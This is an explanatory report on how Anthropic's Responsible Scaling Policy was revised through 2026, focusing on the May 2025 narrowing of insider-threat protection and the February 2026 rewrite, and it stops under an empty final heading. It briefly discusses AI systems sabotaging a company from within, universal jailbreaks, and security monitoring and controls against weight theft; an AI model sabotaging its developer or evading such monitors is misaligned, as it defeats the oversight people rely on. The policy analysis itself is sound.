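# Did Anthropic's employees influence the loosening of its Responsible Scaling Policy?

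## The policy and who can change it

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the public document in which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models, sets out how it manages catastrophic risk from those models. Anthropic issued it in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Some revisions loosened the policy by removing a requirement, narrowing one, or raising the threshold at which one applied. The policy is voluntary, so the people who can change it decide what Anthropic commits to.

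In the clearest documented case of Anthropic employees influencing a major revision of the Responsible Scaling Policy, their influence favoured loosening it. No public record found so far shows that a staff objection, or a formal report through the company's internal channel for suspected breaches, reversed a revision.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the pause

Version 1.0 of the policy covered only catastrophic risks. Anthropic (2023) defined these as devastation on a very large scale, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The central idea was that Anthropic would identify dangerous abilities in advance and specify the protections each one required. If a model reached such an ability before the protections were ready, Anthropic would hold back until they were.

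Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last edition built on this logic. It has four capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons, and the higher one if it can substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The other two concern AI research. A model reaches the first if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, and the second if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

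Each threshold corresponds to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a graded set of safeguards. An ASL includes deployment safeguards against misuse and security safeguards against theft of the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model).

- ASL-2 was the default in version 2.2. It includes usage rules, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and security that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers.
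- ASL-3 requires safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse, and strong protection of the weights against most non-state attackers. The lower weapons threshold triggers both halves. The entry-level researcher threshold triggers only the security half, plus a written case that Anthropic has reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to acceptable levels.
- ASL-4 security would protect the weights against state-level adversaries. Anthropic had not yet written the detailed requirements.

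Anthropic had to run a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last model it had fully assessed. This meant either that effective compute had risen fourfold or that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Anthropic then had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it.

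Pausing training was one of the policy's later steps. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the executive who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were also inadequate, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or, for a security failure, delete its weights. It would also stop training any model of comparable or greater capability until the ASL-3 Security Standard was in place. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic had already reserved the option of lowering the required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world.

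The February 2026 rewrite dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It still promises to delay in particular situations, such as when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable Anthropic model. It keeps the safety levels, but only as labels for protections already in place. For future models, Anthropic now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

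### The versions so far

The dates below are those on which each version took effect.

| Version | Effective date | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First issue |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Redefines ASLs as sets of safeguards; replaces prespecified tests with a written case about each model; lengthens the testing interval from three months to six |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Adds the state-programme weapons threshold; splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
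| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Takes sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders out of the scope of the ASL-3 Security Standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Complete rewrite; introduces Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
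| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons; adjusts when Anthropic must report on single models |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires unredacted Risk Reports to reach at least 200 employees, where earlier text covered all regular-clearance staff |

A Risk Report is Anthropic's public assessment of the danger from its models, due every three to six months. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

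The latest version found for this report is 3.4. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on changes to the policy since the previous report, which may be why some accounts date the version to that month. On November 12, Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article with a bot as co-author, still linked to 3.4 as the current text and found nothing on Anthropic's policy page later than the August report. The wording in force then mattered because, as Zinner recounts, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing two days earlier that it had met the AI research threshold, which versions 3.1 and 3.4 had both revised. Another revision could follow. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish promised on November 5 to publish within weeks an analysis of where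 the company stands against the policy.

The changelog at the back of each edition gives Anthropic's reasons for most changes, sometimes at length, but never names who proposed them. The entry for version 3.0, the largest change, is two sentences long and refers to a separate post.

### How an amendment passes

Version 2.2 and version 3.4 describe the same route for a change to the policy:

1. The chief executive and the RSO propose it.
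2. The Board of Directors approves it, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company.
3. Anthropic publishes the new text and records the differences in the changelog.

The amendment clause requires no waiting period or public consultation. The version 3 series did not change who proposes and approves amendments, but it relaxed the timing of publication. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to update the public text before a change took effect. By version 3.4, it could publish on the effective date. Outsiders therefore have no guaranteed chance to read a change before it takes effect.

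The RSO proposes amendments, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, receives reports of suspected breaches, and makes judgment calls on what the policy means. In version 2.2, Anthropic added that where the text was unintentionally ambiguous, it would follow the judgment of the RSO or the chief executive and aim to clarify the wording in the next update. A new interpretation of the policy could therefore take effect before any Board vote.

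The Board has the final vote, but its membership partly overlaps with the people who make the proposals. Chief executive Dario Amodei is a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs the Board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report in The Standard, lists the members of the Board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. These arrangements are as of October 2026 and do not show who argued for what when the Board took up the revisions of May 2025 or February 2026.

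The LTBT is consulted on amendments to the policy but cannot veto them. Its leverage is mainly indirect, since it generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the Board. It has more direct power over some Risk Reports. When Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the ground that other developers' models would pose the danger anyway, version 3.4 requires both the Board and the LTBT to approve the report.

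Some of Anthropic's safety promises are now in its Roadmap, which the policy's amendment clause does not cover. The Roadmap is "subject to change", and version 3.4 of the policy does not require a Board vote to change it. Anthropic promises to share the Roadmap with the Board, the LTBT and all full-time employees, to discuss changes in its Risk Reports, and to "strive to avoid" weakening a goal merely because it has failed to meet it. Moving a promise from the policy to the Roadmap therefore makes it easier to change later, whatever the reason for the move.

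### The formal part of employees

Ordinary employees have no role in the amendment clause. They do have one in the assessments that Anthropic makes under the policy.

In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic committed to asking internal teams with knowledge of the work for feedback on every Capability Report (the case that a model was safely below a threshold) and every Safeguards Report (the case that the protections were adequate). The feedback was mainly meant to improve later assessments. It would inform the current decision only "in some circumstances", though the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would "likely" seek it before deciding high-stakes issues. If they chose to deploy, they would send the feedback to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust along with their decision.

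Version 3.4 extends this to Risk Reports and makes it somewhat firmer. Anthropic must seek "comprehensive internal feedback" on each report. The chief executive and the RSO receive that feedback before they give final approval, and the Board and the LTBT receive it afterwards. The policy therefore gives employees who think a risk assessment is wrong a route to the directors, but it gives them none for objecting to a proposed amendment, because it does not require management to show staff a draft, ask for comments or pass those comments on.

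The closest thing to a route for employees to complain about amendments was a footnote in version 2.2, in which Anthropic promised to set up pathways for staff "to raise any issues related to this policy", including the overall risk level of its models and difficulties in carrying the policy out. That wording is broad enough to cover complaints about amendments, but it didn't require anyone to respond. The governance section of version 3.4 has no equivalent sentence. Anthropic (2026) notes on its policy page that a separate document on reporting breaches lets employees make informal inquiries, but those inquiries concern possible violations of the policy.

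Employees other than the co-founders may soon receive a special class of stock that carries votes "only on certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's share-sale filing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together could overrule the LTBT. That would matter for control of the company, and so indirectly for the policy. But Anthropic will authorise the stock only once the share sale is complete, so it did not affect any of the policy's nine versions. Version 3.4 also gives shareholders no vote on amendments.

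### Drafting, objecting and reporting

Employees may influence the policy even without a formal role in changing it. Someone has to write the text that the chief executive and the RSO propose, and the RSO is an employee. The changelog includes no names, so evidence about who drafted a revision has to come from other sources, mainly people's accounts of their own part in it. Such an account can show that an employee shaped a change and in which direction, but not that the change would have failed without that employee, because the Board still had to approve it.

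Objections to a change leave much less evidence. The policy does not require Anthropic to record or publish an employee's objection to an amendment, so outsiders cannot tell whether an objection failed or nobody objected. Successful objections may be even harder to detect, because a proposal that colleagues talked the RSO out of would never reach the changelog. The lack of a documented reversal is therefore weaker evidence about private arguments than about published revisions. Comments do sometimes change the text. Five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic issued version 3.1 and explained that "readers" had noted two passages that it could make clearer. It did not say whether these readers were employees or outsiders, and it said that neither edit significantly changed the substance.

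Reporting a breach differs from either, because the person reporting alleges that Anthropic has departed from the text in force. It is also the only one of these acts for which the policy sets out a procedure, including a duty to investigate. But an employee can't use that procedure to object to an amendment's content, because once the Board has properly approved the amendment, the amended text is the standard. The employee could report only a fault in how it passed, such as a failure to consult the LTBT. An amendment can also remove the grounds for a report. After May 14, 2025, for example, a lack of protection against a sophisticated insider no longer counted as a failure to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard.

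A missed deadline contributed to one loosening of the policy. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months, which the company said was to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Anthropic attributed the discovery of the delay to its own review and did not mention a report from an employee.

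## The May 2025 change to protection against insiders

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic issued version 2.2 of its policy, which rewrote one footnote. The footnote limits how far the ASL-3 Security Standard has to protect against insiders, people within the company who might steal model weights. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under ASL-3 protections. An outside researcher suspected from the timing that Anthropic had lowered a requirement it could not meet. In 2026 an employee disclosed that people had held two different views of what the requirement was.

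### The old and new footnotes

The earlier wording comes from version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had been in force for six weeks. In both versions the footnote qualifies the words "internal employees" in a list of attackers that the standard must cover.

| | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk that Anthropic promised to mitigate | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
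| Insiders outside the standard | "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" |
| Definition of a basic insider | None | Someone without persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights |
| Definition of a sophisticated insider | None | Someone who has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access |
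| Further protections promised | As part of preparing for ASL-4 | As part of preparing for "higher security levels" |

Under the old wording, the standard excluded an insider only if that person was both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. The new wording drops "highly" and excludes anyone who meets either condition. An engineer with access to the right systems might steal the weights to sell them, or because a criminal gang is blackmailing her. On a plain reading of the two footnotes, the standard covered her on May 13 but not on May 14.

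The change for insiders working for a state was smaller. In the main text of both versions, Anthropic excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, and gave "insider compromise" as an example of how they might do so. Version 2.1 therefore already excluded insiders recruited by a foreign government in its main text, but its footnote excluded only the highly sophisticated ones. Version 2.2 removed that mismatch. Its main new exclusion was insiders who have access but don't work for a state.

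Anthropic left the rest of the list unchanged, so the standard still covered organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. If a corporate espionage team bribes an engineer who has access, the standard covers the team but not the engineer, and version 2.2 does not specify whether it covers the attack.

### Who counts as a sophisticated insider

Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill. A junior engineer with standing access to a system that processes the weights qualifies, while a gifted hacker in the sales department who cannot get such access is a basic insider. Employees who can request access also count as sophisticated, even if they don't currently have it.

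The definitions also overlap. An employee who can request temporary access but has never done so is a basic insider, because she has no access of either kind, and also a sophisticated insider, because she can request it. Anthropic probably meant to count her as a sophisticated insider. The ambiguity could still matter a good deal, because far more people may be eligible to request access than have it on any given day.

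Anthropic has not published the size of the group. In the changelog, it referred to "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft", but those may not be the same people who meet the definition. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thought the definition could cover a high fraction of technical staff.

His doubt came from the phrase "systems that process model weights", which Anthropic did not explain. If the phrase covers every system for working with a model except a locked-down interface that accepts requests and returns answers, many of the researchers who train, modify or examine models would be sophisticated insiders. The number of sophisticated insiders could be small if the phrase means only the machines that hold the raw weight files.

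Tighter access rules do not necessarily shrink the group. In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access, for which an employee would need a hardware key, a justification and a colleague's approval. By the release of Opus 4, this system applied to any employee who needed access to the weights, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report on how it had met the standard. An engineer moved from persistent to temporary access has fewer chances to steal the weights, but she remains outside the standard because she can still request access.

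Another of the October 2024 plans, to give researchers tools that worked without direct access to the weights, might have had that effect. If those tools replaced the right to request access to the underlying systems, the people using them would become basic insiders. How far this had gone by May 2025 is unknown. Anthropic published one staffing figure in its ASL-3 report, the 5.2% of employees who worked in security or related roles. The standard had called for roughly 5–10%. It did not require a count of sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic did not give one. The question of which insiders the standard covers came up again in a later dispute over data-centre staff.

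### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic described version 2.2 on its policy page as "a minor revision". In the changelog, it argued that the capabilities that trigger the ASL-3 Security Standard did not warrant protection against either group of insiders. Two capability thresholds trigger the standard, and Anthropic made a separate argument for each.

Anthropic wrote that the danger at the lower weapons threshold comes from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. Because relatively few employees might be able to steal a model, Anthropic concluded that they did not significantly affect the risk.

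At the entry-level researcher threshold, Anthropic saw the danger mostly as AI systems acting on their own to sabotage the company from within. A model already running inside the company can do this without anyone stealing its weights.

In its ASL-3 report, Anthropic did not add to these arguments. It listed sophisticated insiders as out of scope and referred readers to version 2.2 for the distinction. But it described several controls that would hinder such an insider. It required a second person to approve access to the weights, and it limited how fast data could leave the computing environments where the weights were stored. A model's weights are so large that a low enough limit would give security staff time to notice and stop someone copying them out. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them over time. It also used honeypots, decoys that reveal an intruder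 who touches them.

The new footnote did not require Anthropic to remove any of these controls. In the launch announcement for Opus 4, Anthropic promised to keep improving its "mitigations against more sophisticated insider threats". The revision therefore changed what the company had to prove about its security, but did not by itself make the weights easier to steal. However, the standard no longer covered these insiders, so Anthropic could slow or stop further work on protecting against them without breaching the standard.

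Another argument for the exclusion, which Anthropic did not make in the changelog, is that strict measures against theft by people whose work requires them to handle the weights would slow research every working day. Such theft is hard to stop. In the discussion that followed Greenblatt's critique, one participant described what stopping it might involve. A randomly chosen colleague would inspect all the code and commands each time someone wanted to do more than basic work with the weights, and the office and data centre would have no internet connection.

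### Greenblatt's objections

Greenblatt published his critique on May 23, the day after the release. He welcomed the new protections for Opus 4, gave Anthropic credit for logging and explaining its revisions, and thought other AI companies' safety policies were mostly worse. But he complained that Anthropic had lowered its security standard at the last minute, with little publicity and for reasons he found dubious.

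He countered the weapons argument by pointing out that a thief may want the model for a different purpose. As models become more valuable, more people have a reason to steal them, and a stolen model could spread widely. Techniques for drawing out a model's abilities also improve, so a copy could become more dangerous after the theft. If he is right, the small number of potential thieves is weak reassurance, since one theft could give many people an unguarded model.

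Anthropic's documents support part of this objection. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic warned that thieves could run a stolen model on outside infrastructure, beyond Anthropic's monitoring and safeguards. This would give them the long, unrestricted interactions that Anthropic's weapons scenarios depend on. In version 2.2, Anthropic noted that its tests of protection against misuse might be impossible to pass if the weights were released, because further training could probably remove a model's safeguards easily.

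Anthropic also relied on a comparison between universal jailbreaks and theft by insiders. A universal jailbreak may well have been more likely in May 2025, and Greenblatt was himself somewhat sympathetic to the view that security mattered less at the weapons threshold. But Anthropic launched Opus 4 with new classifiers, separate AI models that screen requests and answers, to make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. The better those classifiers work, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft, which could weaken Anthropic's comparison.

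Greenblatt thought the AI research threshold was the more serious problem. A model able to do an entry-level researcher's job could speed up AI development considerably, because it would be fast, cheap, and better than humans in some narrow areas. He guessed that a model just over the threshold might make AI research about 1.5 times as fast. A hostile or less careful developer would have good reason to steal such a model and could then use it to build more powerful ones.

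The ASL-3 Security Standard also had to be good enough for every model between that threshold and the next, much higher one. A model reached the upper AI research threshold if it caused a dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as two years of average progress within one year. The company estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years' growth in one would be roughly a 1,000-fold increase (35 × 35). Greenblatt estimated that Anthropic might not have to move to ASL-4 security until AI research was running at about five times its normal speed. He thought the lower threshold should probably trigger ASL-4 security instead.

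Anthropic's case is weakest here. A model that sabotages the company from within is a real danger, but a different one from a rival using a stolen copy, which the changelog does not discuss. And if theft has little to do with the danger at this threshold, as Anthropic's argument implies, there is little reason to require protection of the weights from anyone. Yet Anthropic kept requiring the ASL-3 Security Standard at the lower AI research threshold, and it required at least ASL-4 security at the upper one.

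At the time of Opus 4, though, this objection mostly concerned future models. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections because of Opus 4's performance on weapons-related tests. As late as February 10, 2026, Anthropic had determined that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower AI research threshold, although it found it increasingly difficult to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the whole scheme.

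Anthropic still promised to resist organised cybercrime. Criminals often break into an organisation by hacking an employee and using that person's access. Greenblatt also doubted that, if a large share of technical staff could reach the relevant systems, Anthropic could be highly protected against such criminals without meeting the old requirement on insiders.

The company has a better answer to this one. An employee whose laptop has been hacked is a victim, and the footnote does not clearly exclude an outsider who uses her account. In the ASL-3 report, Anthropic listed the compromise of employee devices, for example through stolen passwords or malware, as one of the six main kinds of attack it had considered. It also argued that requiring a second person's approval makes any one compromised account less likely to expose the weights. A hacker who controlled an engineer's account would still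 need that approval, and would then have to get a very large amount of data past the limits on outgoing traffic.

These controls would also hinder a dishonest engineer, which narrows the practical gap between the old requirement and the new one but doesn't close it. The engineer can give her colleague a believable reason for the request, and she may know which alarms to avoid. The remaining protection depends on how well the controls work, and Anthropic acknowledged in the same report that it was still reducing exceptions and workarounds.

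Greenblatt's last objection was that the change made it harder for employees to assess the company's security and to complain if it fell short. An employee can judge the defences by asking how easily she could steal the weights. Under the old footnote, being able to steal them easily would have been evidence that Anthropic was failing to meet its standard. Under the new one, it is not evidence of failure if she has access to the relevant systems, because the standard does not aim to stop her. Greenblatt thought it would also be harder to persuade colleagues, who can follow an argument about what an employee could do more easily than one about the skills of a criminal group.

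Anthropic did not address this point in the changelog. Employees without access can still run the test on themselves, and finding a way to the weights would count as a failure under version 2.2. But they probably know the least about how the systems work, and the standard no longer has to stop the staff who are best placed to spot a weakness. Those staff can still report other failings, such as missing audits or poor defences against outside hackers. Greenblatt doubts in any case that pressure from ordinary employees has much influence on high-stakes decisions.

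### Was Anthropic in breach before the change?

Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before May 14. He reasoned that a company whose security already met the old standard would have had little need to lower it just before a release. He said outsiders could not rule this out, but he did not claim to have shown a breach.

The ASL-3 Security Standard applied to Opus 4 by the time of its release. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the protections as a precaution, since it had not yet determined whether the model's abilities required them. Under the policy, the standard applied if Anthropic could not rule out the need for it, and the company reported that it could not.

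The duty to protect the weights could also begin before the release, because the policy covered storing a model as well as deploying it. For Anthropic to have been in breach of version 2.1, all of the following would need to have been true at some point before May 14:

- Anthropic had already concluded that it could not show Opus 4 to be safely below the weapons threshold.
- Its security did not meet the old requirement on insiders.
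- It had neither put equivalent interim measures in place nor deleted the weights.

The date of Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 is not public. After releasing the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next most advanced model whether or not it had found them necessary, so it could have been working towards the standard for weeks before the standard became binding. If it reached its conclusion after May 14, it did so within the eight days before Opus 4's release. That would have been quick, because Anthropic observed that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold. A conclusion before May 14 therefore seems more likely, but this is an inference from the schedule.

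Even less is known about the state of the company's security. Anthropic reported that outside auditors had examined its initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. It did not say when the audits took place or whether any of the suggestions concerned insiders. The old footnote was also vague. Anthropic had promised to mitigate "most insider risk", and it could have argued that engineers with access to the weights made up the remainder. Even someone who fully understood the company's systems might have struggled to say whether they met the old requirement.

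The policy's examples of interim measures included keeping the weights on a single-purpose, isolated network. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to share a plan for such measures with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They did not have to publish it, so outsiders might not have known it existed.

Greenblatt listed several ways in which Anthropic could have stayed within its policy:

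- It may have had measures that met the old standard for a while but cost too much to keep. It could also have deleted any copies of the weights outside secure storage until the revision took effect.
- A late security assessment may have found a weakness, and Anthropic may have used temporary measures until it changed the policy. Greenblatt thought it would be bad for compliance to depend on an assessment made so late.
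- Anthropic may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after the revision. He hoped that this was not what happened, and thought it would be especially bad if the company had delayed its tests until the bar was lower.

He did not include another possible explanation. Anthropic was about to publish a report claiming that it met the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anyone preparing that report would have had to compare the company's controls with the wording of the policy, and may have noticed that the old footnote committed the company to more than it had ever meant to deliver. That would explain the timing without a breach, but it would also mean that the public had been relying on a stronger promise than the one Anthropic was working to keep.

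The changelog gives limited support to the idea that the revision only clarified what Anthropic had meant all along. Anthropic tended to label edits it considered clarifications, as it did for several changes in version 2.0. For version 2.2, it wrote that the update "excludes" the two groups and that previously it had explicitly excluded only a narrower one. That describes a change in what the standard covered, although the word "explicitly" means a broader exclusion may already have been understood but not written down.

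Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly to the question of compliance. In its May 2025 statements, it explained why it thought the exclusion was reasonable but did not address whether it had met the earlier requirement. In October 2024, it had already disclosed four ways in which it fell short of the first version of its policy. By late May 2026, its public log had no similar entry for the weeks before version 2.2. That could mean that there was no breach, that nobody identified one, or that Anthropic decided not to publish it.

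Greenblatt did not think a temporary lapse over Opus 4 would have been very dangerous in itself. He was more troubled that the public had to take the company's word for it, and he wanted more outside auditing before anyone relied on such policies for much more powerful models.

### Two readings of the standard

Nine months later, Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the February 2026 rewrite, gave the first known account of how people inside the company had understood the standard. He described confusion about the company's goal. Some people believed it was to prevent even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them. Others believed the goal was lower and did not include protection against sophisticated insiders.

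Looking back, Karnofsky thought that the stricter reading of the aim was ambitious but unrealistic in the time Anthropic ended up having. He considered the looser reading achievable but not very ambitious. He believed that Anthropic probably met it, and would probably have done so even without measures such as its limits on outgoing data.

Karnofsky was well placed to know, having joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main focus. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says he began pushing for the later rewrite in February 2025, three months before the footnote changed. He was also defending that rewrite when he gave this account, and an example of an unrealistic requirement helped his case. He did not say whether he had played any part in version 2.2.

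His account makes it more plausible that Anthropic's security fell short of the old footnote, at least on the stricter reading. If protection against employees with authorised access was out of reach in the time available, the company is unlikely to have achieved it by May 14. But his account also strengthens the innocent explanation. People who had always understood that the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders could have seen the revision as a correction to the text, and would not have thought Anthropic was in breach the day before. The old policy gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgment on ambiguous wording, so much depends on how those two people read the footnote, which Karnofsky did not say.

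Anthropic's ASL-3 report put limits on outgoing data first among the new security measures for Opus 4, and Karnofsky recalled that they had taken up a large part of the company's effort. If he is right that Anthropic probably met the lower standard without them, the limits went beyond what version 2.2 required. Part of the reason may be that some of the people involved were working towards the stricter goal, although Karnofsky did not make that connection. He considered the limits a reasonable bet, but worried that focusing on such measures had led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security improvements.

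In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him that they aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. He had thought this unachievable, and he had similar doubts about part of the ASL-3 text. His recollection is second-hand and mainly concerns the ASL-4 standard, so it is not evidence of what anyone thought about the footnote. It does suggest that others besides Karnofsky's stricter camp expected more than Anthropic could deliver.

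Karnofsky described a disagreement about what the standard meant, not about whether to change it. An employee who held the stricter view might have opposed the revision as a retreat, or welcomed it because the policy would now match what the company was able to do. Someone who held the looser view might hardly have noticed the revision. Karnofsky did not say how many people held each view, how senior they were, or whether they knew they disagreed before May 14. He named nobody who objected to the revision or asked for it.

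It is not known who first suggested the change that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer formally proposed. No public statement has been found in which an Anthropic employee, named or anonymous, argued for or against the change at the time.

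## The February 2026 rewrite and the staff member who led it

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the company's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, published a long personal account of it the same day. He took "significant responsibility" for the change and favoured nearly all of it. No comparable account by an employee is known for any other revision.

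### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had previously described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the new policy drops this language. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet even the commitments it still makes regardless of what its competitors do.

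Anthropic no longer commits itself to stricter security for future models. In version 3.0, the closest equivalent to the old ASL-4 security is Security Level 4 on a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, developed for protecting model weights. Anthropic includes this level only in its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic also merged its two AI research thresholds and kept the upper one's test, which was two years' progress in a single year. It dropped the entry-level researcher threshold. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. Crossing it would probably not have forced a pause, since ASL-3 security was already in place, but it would have required Anthropic to make a written case about the risks from misaligned models, a duty that the rewrite also removed.

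Anthropic also changed the list of dangers, adding sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive assets and dropping radiological and nuclear weapons. It also dropped cyber operations, which the old policy had marked for study without setting a threshold. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these omissions in the new text.

Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders in May 2025. The February 2026 rewrite brought it back in a much stronger form, but as advice. At the new AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers restrict even their chief executive and most privileged engineers, so that a malicious insider with full access could not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan for that threshold is the more modest one of logging all critical development work and having AI systems search the logs for suspicious behaviour, including by staff.

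Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any protection already in place. It still promises safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. The rewrite loosened the commitments that would apply when its models became more dangerous.

### The delays Anthropic still promises

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means those that reach the new AI research threshold.

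- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk and delay until it does.

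Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that adopts a significantly better safeguard, if Anthropic could copy it at similar cost. It will not necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

Anthropic promises no delay in the situation between these two, where at least one close competitor has weak safeguards. Karnofsky thought this was a fair description of the industry, since he believed that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He wrote that the conditional promises mostly signalled Anthropic's intentions, and he considered both their benefits and their drawbacks "pretty low". Anthropic often cannot tell how strong a competitor's safeguards are or what that competitor's unreleased models can do.

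The old policy also had an exception for reckless competitors, so its commitments were never wholly unconditional. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do so or if it has a clear lead. This shifts the burden of proof, because Anthropic may now go ahead when the evidence about competitors is unclear, as it usually will be, whereas the old policy favoured caution.

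### What Anthropic added

Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks, including any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds relatively little to the risk from other developers' models. If Anthropic relies on that comparison to go ahead while the industry-wide risk is high, it must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

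The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One is to attempt unconventional "moonshot" research into protecting systems from the world's best-resourced attackers. Another is for Anthropic's internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses.

Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version is so heavily redacted that readers cannot judge its conclusions. In that case, at least one reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic receives a nearly complete copy within a week of the Board. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days and cannot stop the reviewer from criticising its conduct. Karnofsky conceded that the threshold for mandatory review should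 ideally be lower, and attributed its level partly to a lack of time. He also thought independent reviewers would be hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become major donors to them. Anthropic planned to seek reviews before they were required, starting with its first Risk Report.

Williams and Freund valued both new documents, especially the coverage of internal models. But they pointed out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They thought it could have made more firm commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a Board vote before it deploys models above a certain capability level.

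### How Karnofsky came to lead the rewrite

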